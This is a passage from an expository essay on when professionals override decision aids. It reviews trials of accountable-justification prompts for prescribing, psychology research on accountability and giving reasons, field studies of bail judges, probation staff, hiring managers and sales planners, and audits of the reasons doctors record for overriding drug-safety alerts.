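Clinical trials have tested a similar requirement in real decisions. An *accountable justification* is a prompt that requires a clinician to type a reason, visible to colleagues, before going against a guideline. The best-known trial, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016), used it to discourage antibiotics for respiratory infections they don't help, such as colds and flu. The researchers randomly assigned 47 practices with 248 clinicians to different combinations of three interventions, or to none. The other two interventions were a list of alternative treatments and a monthly email comparing each clinician with the lowest prescribers.

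Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices where clinicians had to justify themselves, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices, where clinicians received only some education about the guidelines. The justifications therefore account for about seven percentage points, less than half of the total fall in the first group.

Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, then followed the practices for a year after the interventions stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates:

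| | When the interventions stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification practices and the controls shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, a difference that could be chance. The clinicians who had received comparison emails were still clearly below the controls. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly notice when a prompt disappears, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. Typing reasons for 18 months seems to have changed clinicians' habits less than it changed what they did while someone might read those reasons.

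An earlier pilot, Persell, Doctor and colleagues' *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), tested the same three interventions on 28 clinicians in one Chicago clinic. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, with final rates of 4.7% with the justification prompt and 5.9% without it. Being in the trial may itself have changed the clinicians' prescribing, because they knew that researchers were watching or because they talked to one another. With so few inappropriate prescriptions left to prevent, the pilot could hardly have detected a benefit from the prompt.

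The result for opioids was weaker. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) covered 22,616 patients with new pain at 48 practices. All the clinicians saw a guideline when they entered an opioid order, and some also had to type a reason. After adjustment, the odds of an opioid prescription were 26% lower where clinicians had to give reasons, but the confidence interval ran from 54% lower to 18% higher. Patients at those practices were also no less likely to be on long-term opioids during the following year.

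This doesn't prove the prompt was useless. Clinicians prescribed opioids to only 3.1% of the patients, not the 15% to 20% expected from earlier figures, so there was much less overprescribing to prevent. The hospital systems had also asked the researchers to drop a feature of the antibiotic prompt that entered "no justification given" in the record if a clinician left the box empty. Without it, a clinician could ignore the request without colleagues seeing that in the record.

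The timing of the prompt may also matter. Across all the groups, clinicians went ahead with the opioid 88% of the time after the alert. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the clinicians had already considered the alternatives and decided before entering the order. If so, clinicians prompted at that point would be defending a decision they had already made, unless they had learned to expect the prompt.

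The largest of these trials by number of practices tested alerts meant to reduce unnecessary care for older patients. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 practices with 371 clinicians. Half of the practices received alerts that described the harms of overuse and the professional norm. Clinicians who went ahead with a prostate cancer blood test for a man over 75, or a urine test without a specific reason for an older woman, also had to type a justification. The alert for intensive diabetes treatment didn't require one.

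After 18 months, compared with education alone, the alerts had reduced prostate tests by 8.7 per 100 men, unexplained urine tests by 5.5 per 100 women tested, and diabetes overtreatment by 1.4 per 100 patients. The reduction was smallest for diabetes overtreatment, where nobody had to give a reason. That fits the idea that justifications matter, but stopping a drug is also a bigger step than skipping a test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

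Better documentation could also explain the urine result. The researchers counted a test as unexplained if the record contained no diagnosis code to support it, so clinicians could lower the count by adding a code and still ordering the test. Total urinalyses fell by only about one per 100 women, which suggests that much of the improvement came from added codes rather than fewer tests. The added codes still make the record more useful, provided they are true.

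HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that prostate testing rose again in the year after the alerts stopped and the difference in diabetes treatment disappeared, but the reduction in unexplained urine tests persisted.

All these trials measured whether clinicians followed the guideline more often, which can happen without their decisions improving. A prompt that appears only when clinicians depart from the advice makes every departure more trouble, including justified ones. Suppose a ward's doctors would override a score 90 times, wisely in 60 cases and unwisely in 30, and a tiresome prompt deters a third of both. Unwise overrides would fall from 30 to 20, which the hospital might call a success, but wise ones would also fall from 60 to 40. This risk is small for needless antibiotics, because the researchers excluded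 patients whose other illnesses might have justified a prescription. It is greater for discharges, because the doctor may well know something that isn't included in the score. Tao and colleagues avoided this bias against overriding by requiring reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it.

### Who will ask, and what they will ask about

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean a person's expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else. In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that its effects depend heavily on when people learn they will be accountable. People who know before they form an opinion tend to look for weaknesses in their own thinking, so that they won't look foolish later, while those who find out after committing themselves tend to defend what they have said.

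In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence in a murder case, with the incriminating facts either first or last. People who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever came first when judging the defendant's guilt, and so did people who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. The order had no such effect on people who knew this before they started reading.

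People who know their audience's view often just move towards it. If a consultant is known to dislike overrides, a junior doctor can satisfy the consultant by following the score, without thinking any harder about the patient. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people don't know the audience's views and expect it to be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for their reasons.

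They also distinguished *process accountability*, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, from *outcome accountability*, in which they answer for how it turned out. In the studies they reviewed, process accountability generally led to better judgement. For example, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people who expected their decision process to be assessed were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing product they had chosen earlier. Someone who answers only for the result has a motive to continue, because a late success would vindicate the original choice.

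A later and much larger study complicates this. In 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. The process group was better at sharing useful knowledge with others.

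The results are compatible if the number of decisions matters. A person who is judged on one outcome, which is mostly luck, can learn little from it and has reason to defend the decision, whereas ten months of scored forecasts can show people which of their habits work.

### When giving reasons does harm

Having to explain a choice can make it worse. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at .55, compared with .11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons made college course choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

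Wilson and Schooler argued that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words and then choose on that basis, even if those reasons had little to do with their first reaction. It is easier to write that a jam is chunky than to describe its balance of sweet and sour. The jam study had only about 50 participants, and a student may reasonably disagree with an expert about jam. Other studies used better measures. In 1993, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine reported in 1999 that basketball fans who listed reasons for their predictions picked fewer winners of real games than fans who didn't.

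Polanyi's example of a skill that people can't put into words was recognising a face, and describing a face does make people worse at recognising it. In 2014, a large group of laboratories repeated a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, in which people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick out the robber from a set of photographs. People who wrote a description of his face shortly before seeing the photographs identified him about 16 percentage points less often than people who had done an unrelated task. When they wrote it straight after the video, the gap was about four points.

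An experienced doctor's impression of a frail patient may be closer to recognising a face than to checking a list. If Dr Lewis has to find a reason first, the steady walk may come to mind because it is easy to describe, and the forecast may then depend too much on it. A 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger suggests that accountability can add to this problem. People predicted students' grades from a useful fact, the hours each student studied, mixed with irrelevant details. Those who expected to justify their predictions were influenced more by the irrelevant details. As a precaution, doctors could enter the probability before the reason, which would record their impression before the search for words could change it. No experiment described here tested that order on doctors.

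Written reasons can also entrench a belief. In 1980, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case histories that suggested risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. The researchers then revealed that the cases were invented. People still partly believed in the connection, and those who had written an explanation for it held on to it more strongly. A doctor who has written down why a patient is fit to leave may similarly be slower to react when the patient's daughter phones to say that she can't stay with the patient.

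Asking people for a reason against their choice may help. Also in 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and state how confident they were. Writing a reason for the chosen answer didn't reduce their overconfidence, but writing a reason against it made their confidence more realistic. Dr Lewis's entry named events that would count against the discharge, but gave no argument against sending her home. Adding the line "She may be back because she lives alone after 10 March" would be enough.

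## Field studies of overrides scored against outcomes

None of these experiments shows whether the overrides professionals make at work turn out well. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this. Researchers have since counted overrides by judges, probation staff, hiring managers and sales planners, and compared the results with what would have happened if the formula had been followed.

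### Bail judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

In a 2025 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with separate scores for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

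Simply counting how many released defendants get into trouble could reward strict judges, who may release only the safest people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with the 80% whom the algorithm scores as safest. If *M* is the share of the judge's released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest, and *A* is the share the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, the effect of the judge's discretion is

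*M* − *A*.

The difference is zero for a judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends but ranks them in the same order. It is positive if the judge made worse choices about whom to release than the algorithm would have, and negative if the judge made better ones.

*A* is hard to measure because some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail. The researchers solved this by comparing judges, since the court's rota gave each judge a more or less random share of the cases that came in at a given time. The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone in this group, so their misconduct rates for it should be close to the rate if the whole group were released. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate for the group against the share the judge released, fitted a straight line and read off its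 value at 100%, which was 13.8%. A judge who also released 84.5% of defendants, and saw 16% of them miss court or face a new arrest, would therefore be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. The researchers repeated the calculation at other cut-offs to cover the full range of release rates.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. About 69% of judges would have done better by choosing the same number of people to release at random. On average, judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 missed court dates and new arrests a year.

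The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results, because the margin of error around the 69% runs from about 42% to 97%. The 69% depends on an estimate of how many defendants would have got into trouble if the court had released everyone. The main estimate is 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among people the judges released, which would mean judges had been jailing the safer defendants. But the margin of error on the 14.7% is about two points either way. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. The share was at least 87% when the researchers relied less on the straight line, and 95% when they replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model.

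With 62 judges, a few could beat the algorithm by luck. To check, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After they allowed for noise, a judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the first half was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second, so the differences between judges were largely real. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to say reliably who belonged to the 10%, so a court couldn't use them to leave discretion only to its best judges.

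### A goal set by law

The researchers could score the judges only because they knew what the judges were supposed to achieve. In that city, the law lets bail judges consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. The court tells them not to pursue other aims, such as punishing someone for refusing to admit guilt.

A judge might care little about missed court dates and concentrate on preventing violence, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only new arrests for violent offenses. The results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

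About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the rates at which they released white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. These judges also tended to be more accurate, so a willingness to accept more misconduct in order to treat the two groups more equally doesn't explain the other judges' poor results.

Finally, a judge who quietly favours some group, such as young people, could look bad overall and still choose well within each age group. When the researchers split the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

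These checks can detect an aim only if it is tied to a characteristic the researchers examined. They would miss a judge who released people to let them keep a job or look after a child, because the researchers didn't split the cases by employment or family. Angelova and colleagues accept that such a judge would have fallen short of the legal standard but might not have predicted badly.

### What the better judges added

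The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and weighed the inputs to its formula similarly. The difference in their performance seems to come from information outside the formula. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the formula's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

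For example, the weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were easier on defendants whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to recent cases. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rates hardly changed.

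In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race. The sample is small, and the judges described their general practice, so their answers can't show why any of them released a particular person.

The better judges' results may reflect treatment as well as better prediction. These judges required treatment for drug or alcohol problems more often, by 9.3 percentage points for defendants with the same score. If treatment reduces misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at telling who is dangerous.

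The setting also gave judges little chance to notice a broken leg. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video, lasted under five minutes and typically included no questions from the judge. A doctor who has examined a patient and watched her climb the stairs has more information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds mixed results in studies comparing human and algorithmic predictions, and limited evidence on when overrides help. The bail study is strong evidence about one court, but its 90% figure is not a general rate of bad overrides.

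### Raising and lowering offenders' risk levels

Prison and probation services in Canada have used the Level of Service inventories, which turn a checklist of facts about an offender into a score and a risk level. Staff may then move the person to another level. Because the original level stays on file, researchers can check which level predicted reoffending better.

*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) compared original and overridden risk levels with reoffending for 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff changed the level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of the changes were increases. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

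In *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), the master's thesis on which the article draws, the original levels predicted violent, non-violent and general reoffending significantly better than the changed levels did among people convicted of violent or sexual offences. The changed levels were slightly better at predicting new sexual offences, though the difference could be due to chance. Staff who raise a sex offender's level may well be thinking about that one outcome. If so, scoring their overrides against all reoffending, most of which is not sexual, would count them as mistakes even if staff were right about the risk of a new sexual offence.

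Another pair of figures for Ontario looks far worse for the staff. Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, cite an analysis of 38,689 people that measured how often a predictor ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. Guessing would give 50%. The score reached 74%, and the override only 45.6%. The second figure probably measures how well the override alone predicts reoffending, not how well the risk levels predict it after staff have changed them. If staff left about 85% of people where they were, as in Orton and colleagues' sample, the final levels would still rank most pairs as the score did and couldn't fall below 50%. Staff mostly override people with low scores, who reoffend less than others, so a figure below 50% for the override alone is unsurprising and is little evidence of whether the changes were wise.

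Frechette and Lussier also cite a smaller study in which overrides improved prediction. It included only 19 overrides, so two or three people behaving differently could have changed the result.

Their own analysis asks whom staff override. It covers 15,744 people who began a sentence in Quebec between 2008 and 2011. Staff there used the power much less than in Ontario, changing the level of 650 people, and about three-quarters of the changes were increases. The rate varied enormously between groups:

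| Group | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.1% |
| Moderate score or higher | 2.3% |
| Low or very low score | 12.6% |
| Low or very low score, convicted of a violent or sexual offence | 29.8% |
| The same, and intimidating or controlling in manner | 54.1% |

Staff raised the level of every overridden person in the last group. People with a job or a high-school diploma were also more likely to have their level raised, although both usually go with lower risk. Staff therefore appeared to be contradicting the score in the very cases where there was good reason for it to be low.

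Frechette and Lussier offer a different explanation. Staff may agree that a man convicted of domestic violence is unlikely to reoffend, but raise his risk level so that he is supervised more closely, because a new offence would be so serious. The override is then a decision about how to manage him, not a forecast.

It is hard to tell from later reoffending which explanation is right, because closer supervision may prevent offences. Suppose staff raise the supervision levels of 100 low-scoring men, 20 of whom would otherwise have reoffended, and only ten do. An analyst who sees only the ten would conclude that the men had never been high-risk and the staff had misjudged them. If the supervision had prevented nothing, all 20 would have reoffended and the staff's judgement would have looked more accurate.

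### Hiring and sales forecasts

In 2018, the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of 15 companies that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. The managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner.

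When a manager passed over a green applicant and hired that person later, the green applicant tended to stay longer than the yellow one the manager had preferred. This is evidence against the explanation that workers left early because such managers ran unpleasant workplaces. Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays to get better workers, and found no sign that the workers hired as exceptions were more productive. As with the bail judges, they could test only those other goals of the managers for which they had data.

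In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners routinely adjusted a computer's prediction of demand. In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. This fits Meehl's advice to depart from a formula only for clear-cut facts. A planner who knows about a big promotion has a reason for a large change, while one who cuts a forecast by 3% may only be tinkering. Reductions were also much more likely to help than increases, which more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attributed this to optimism.

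Sales planners' overrides are also easier to score than those of judges and probation staff. Planners usually find out what sold whether or not they changed the forecast, and changing it does little to change what customers want. The computer's forecast and the planner's can therefore be compared with the same result each month.

### Testing for knowledge the formula lacks

People can do worse than a formula and still know something it doesn't. In 2023, Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. It starts from the assumption that an expert adds nothing. If so, once someone has all the data available to the formula, the expert's forecast should give no further clue to the outcome. For doctors forecasting readmissions, the test would work like this:

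1. Sort the patients into pairs whose recorded data are the same, or nearly so.
2. Calculate the Brier score of the doctors' real forecasts.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' forecasts. Then calculate the Brier score again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 999.
5. See how many of the 999 shuffled sets score at least as well as the real one. If very few do, the doctors probably knew something that wasn't in the data.

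Swapping the forecasts is fair because the two patients have the same inputs to the formula. If the doctors also couldn't tell them apart, it shouldn't matter which patient gets which forecast.

Suppose there are 20 such pairs, each with one patient who came back and one who didn't. In every pair, the doctors gave one patient a 10% chance of coming back and the other 20%, and in 15 pairs the patient who came back had the higher forecast. The real forecasts have a Brier score of 0.35, compared with an average of 0.375 for the shuffled ones. If coin tosses decided which patient got the higher forecast, it would go to the one who came back in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time, so the doctors had probably noticed something, such as who was steady on her feet.

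The forecasts in this example are still poor, because half the patients came back and the doctors never gave anyone more than a 20% chance of doing so. The test doesn't detect such errors, since swapping forecasts within pairs doesn't change their overall level. It can show that the doctors have useful information, but not that they use it well. Alur and colleagues applied it to emergency doctors' decisions to admit or send home patients with bleeding in the gut. The decisions contained information that a standard screening score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. That result supports Dawes and colleagues' preference for adding what doctors see to the formula.

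The pairs have to be close matches. If one patient in each pair is slightly older and the formula includes age, doctors could pass the test just by noticing age. Doctors could also fail the test while knowing a great deal about something other than readmission. For example, a doctor who decides whom to send home based on the patients' wishes may have no extra information about who will be readmitted.

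*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to college advisers at Georgia State University. A randomised trial there had given 520 students intensive advising, supported by a program that flagged students at risk, while 517 others had ordinary advisers. After four years, the first group had higher grades and more course credits, and after six years more of them had graduated. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 universities in the trial with significant benefits, so it was a good place to study what the advisers contributed.

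The five advisers had logged 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 actions such as correcting a student's timetable or referring the student for career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues compared the later grades and continued enrolment of students who received each action with those of students who had the same recorded data but didn't receive it. Five actions were associated with statistically significant differences, and these made up about two-thirds of all the actions the advisers took. In the comments they typed after meetings, the advisers also mentioned money troubles, family circumstances and career plans, which the program had no data on.

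This is weaker evidence of expertise than it would be for a forecast, because advice is meant to change what happens. A useful action would pass the test even if advisers had handed it out at random, because the students who got it would have done better than similar students who didn't. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind aren't enough to establish that help was well targeted, and they treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient. With 20 actions to test, about one should also pass by chance for each outcome.

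The study also lacked the program's past risk predictions, so it can't show when an adviser disagreed with the program. It shows only that advisers seem to have used information beyond the student's file.

### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

A recommendation may affect whom others blame for a decision as well as inform the person making it, but studies that count overrides usually treat it only as information to accept or reject. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the two effects using a change in Kentucky's bail law. Judges could already hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

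In Albright's model, a judge weighs two kinds of criticism. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant misbehaves if released without money bail, and *B* the blame the judge would then face. Let *j* be the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and *K* the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. The judge demands money if

*p* × *B* > *j* × *K*.

If *p* is 20%, *B* is 10, *j* is 50% and *K* is 3, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge demands money. A recommendation to release gives the judge an excuse, which halves the blame to 5 and lowers the left side to 1. The judge then releases the same defendant without money, even though the judge's opinion of the risk hasn't changed.

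The decisions changed as this model predicts. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. That share then rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Among people just below the high-risk line, the recommendation itself raised the share released without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

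Albright gives a range because the law also obliged judges to consider the risk rating, which some had previously ignored. She estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. As a further check, she looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could tell without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

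This is good evidence that a recommendation affects decisions apart from the information in it, but less direct evidence that blame is the reason. Albright didn't measure what judges feared. The legislature's advice may have changed their view of what was right, or following it may just have been easier, since a judge who departed from it had to give a reason, even if only a couple of words over the telephone. Albright is more cautious in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, attributing the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

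The effect on jails may also have been small. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The two findings are compatible, because someone who could have paid bail is released whether or not a judge requires it.

If recommendations do shift blame, a count of overrides misses the cases where people disagreed with the recommendation but followed it. A judge may release a defendant he thinks is dangerous because the algorithm advises it. A doctor may keep a patient in hospital whom she would have discharged, because a readmission would be hard to explain after ignoring the score. The overrides that do happen come from people who felt sure or secure enough to take the blame, and their results may be better or worse than the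 avoided overrides would have produced.

### When nobody recorded the goal

Bail decisions are unusual in having a single permitted goal, which researchers can measure. Angelova and colleagues point out that judges may pursue several goals when sentencing, while the algorithms that advise them often predict outcomes relevant to only some of those goals. Researchers therefore can't tell from reoffending rates whether a lenient judge misjudged the risk or had another aim.

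The same doubt applies to the sales planners. Fildes and colleagues saw optimism in the planners' upward changes, but a planner who would rather have spare stock than empty shelves might raise a forecast on purpose. This would make the forecast less accurate but might still be what the company wanted.

Scoring overrides made for different goals together can even reverse the conclusion about someone's judgement. Suppose 30% of the applicants whom a hiring test marks green leave within six months, and a manager hires 100 yellow applicants instead. The manager hires 50 of them only to cover the Christmas rush, and 28 leave. The manager expects the other 50 to stay, and 12 of them leave, a rate of 24%, which is better than the rate for green applicants. But the combined rate for all 100 is 40%, which makes the manager look like a poor judge of who will stay.

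A researcher with notes of each hire's purpose, written at the time of hiring, could separate the two groups in a few minutes. Without the notes, the manager can see who left and then say they were the Christmas hires.

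## Audits of what professionals write down

Many hospitals already collect the kind of notes the hiring manager lacked. When a doctor overrides a drug-safety alert, such as a warning that two drugs interact or that the patient has an allergy, the software often prompts for a reason and stores it. Auditors can compare these entries with the patients' charts.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* reports that 26.4% of overrides were appropriate when the alert suggested changing a drug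 because of the patient's age, and only 2.2% when the suggestion was based on kidney function. A high override rate therefore doesn't show whether the clinicians or the alerts are at fault, though the recorded reasons should help.

### How the menu affects the answer

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected a year of interaction alerts from ten US sites. Users overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts and chose a reason from a menu for 71% of those overrides. Two sites required a reason. At the other eight, the share of overrides with a reason ranged from 8% to 82%.

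The sites offered 177 different reasons in total, on menus of three to 100 options. Half of the 177 had nothing to do with drug interactions, because many sites used one list for every kind of alert. A doctor who was warned about an interaction between two drugs could answer "Patient is NOT pregnant", and users chose irrelevant reasons like this nearly 85,000 times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many people pick the top item, or any item, to get on with the order.

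Three kinds of reason made up 78% of those chosen: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction didn't matter clinically, or the benefit outweighed the risk. These figures are a poor guide to how American doctors think, because one site supplied two-thirds of all the reasons, and only five of the ten sites offered monitoring as an option, although it was the most popular reason overall.

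Seidling, Paterno and colleagues (2010), in *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides*, tested the effect of the menu more directly. They compared two hospital prescribing systems that used the same database of interactions. Doctors chose a reason from a list in one system and typed it in the other. Across 15,636 alerts in one year, the listed reasons matched the typed ones in only 46% of cases. The doctors who typed gave many reasons that weren't on the list, and often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two sites, but a doctor can't choose an explanation that the menu doesn't include. Typed answers are harder to count, however, because doctors word the same reason differently. They wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways.

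Some menus offer phrases that give no reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where users overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years. In 38% of the overrides, the entry was "No Overridden Reason Selected". In another 53%, it was a phrase such as "Physician Approved Override" or "Physician Clinical Judgement", which means only that a doctor made a decision. Users added a comment to about one override in 300, and 68% of the comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

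Two researchers then checked the charts for 307 of the overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. They had sampled rare alerts much more heavily than common ones, so 79% isn't the rate for the hospitals as a whole. Still, many appropriate overrides clearly had no useful reason on file, and nobody could have distinguished them from the inappropriate ones by reading the entries. HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1*, a specification for medical record software, calls for systems to capture overridden drug alerts and the reasons for overriding them, but a system full of entries like these could arguably meet that requirement.

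### What a stock phrase tells a reviewer

A stock phrase would still be useful if doctors chose it mainly when the override was sound. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 overrides (29%) appropriate. Prescribers' most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past. They gave it for 58 of the 85 appropriate overrides (68%) and 122 of the 204 inappropriate ones (60%).

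The likelihood ratio is 68/60, or about 1.14, so a reviewer who reads that the patient has tolerated the drug should raise their estimate of the chance that the override was appropriate from 29% to only 32%. The ratio is close to the 1.06 in the invented example of doctors telling acceptable stories about their overrides. Most of the overrides that reviewers accepted involved a temporary drop or fluctuation in kidney function, which a reader can't learn from the phrase.

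A reviewer may also take a phrase to mean something the doctor didn't intend. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined intensive care units where prescribers could choose "Inaccurate warning" as the reason for an override but then couldn't add a comment. They chose it in only 268 of 26,501 overrides, which suggests they weren't just clicking the first option. Reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 allergy overrides that had this reason and 21 of the 30 dose overrides, but none of the 15 interaction overrides.

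In those 15 cases, the interaction was real and could have harmed the patient. The researchers suggest that the prescribers may have meant the risk was acceptable in a unit where staff watch patients closely. Or the prescribers may not have known about the interaction. A comment of a few words could have shown which was true.

A promise to monitor is more useful, because a reviewer can find out whether the doctor kept it. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, did this for overrides at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They first set aside overrides that were unsafe whatever the doctor did next. For the rest, they looked in the charts for evidence:

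| Reason the doctor chose | What the reviewer looked for | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor | The right test, by a deadline set for each drug | 43 of 121 cases |
| Will adjust dose | A changed dose, or monitoring and any change it called for | 21 of 35 cases |
| Patient has already tolerated both drugs | Enough time on the newer drug for it to reach a steady level | 63 of 78 cases |

Doctors had therefore kept only about a third of their promises to monitor. They may have meant to order the test and forgotten, but the software let them order it as they dismissed the alert. At nearly all of Wright and colleagues' sites, doctors would have had to order it separately.

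Slight and colleagues sampled the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so promises may be more reliable in ordinary practice. They also found that a missing reason doesn't always mean the doctor had none. In 80 cases, the doctor chose "Other" and typed nothing, but the reviewer found a possible reason elsewhere in the notes for 70 of them. However, a reason found in the chart later may not be the one the doctor acted on.

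### Reasons in the doctor's own words

Many doctors don't give a specific reason for an override even when they can type one in their own words. US Veterans Affairs medical centres required doctors to type a reason when they overrode the most serious drug interaction alerts. Amy Grizzle and colleagues studied a year of these entries from six centres in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (2007). According to *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a summary of the study, 53% of the overrides of serious alerts had no reason. Of the reasons given, 43% were useful to the pharmacists who checked the orders, so about one override in five had a useful reason.

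Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, read every justification that primary care clinicians typed in three pilot projects in Chicago in 2019. The projects used alerts to discourage opioids, risky medicines for older adults, and unnecessary prostate and urine tests. Clinicians who went ahead got an accountable justification prompt like the one in the antibiotic trial. If they left it blank, the software noted that in the visit record.

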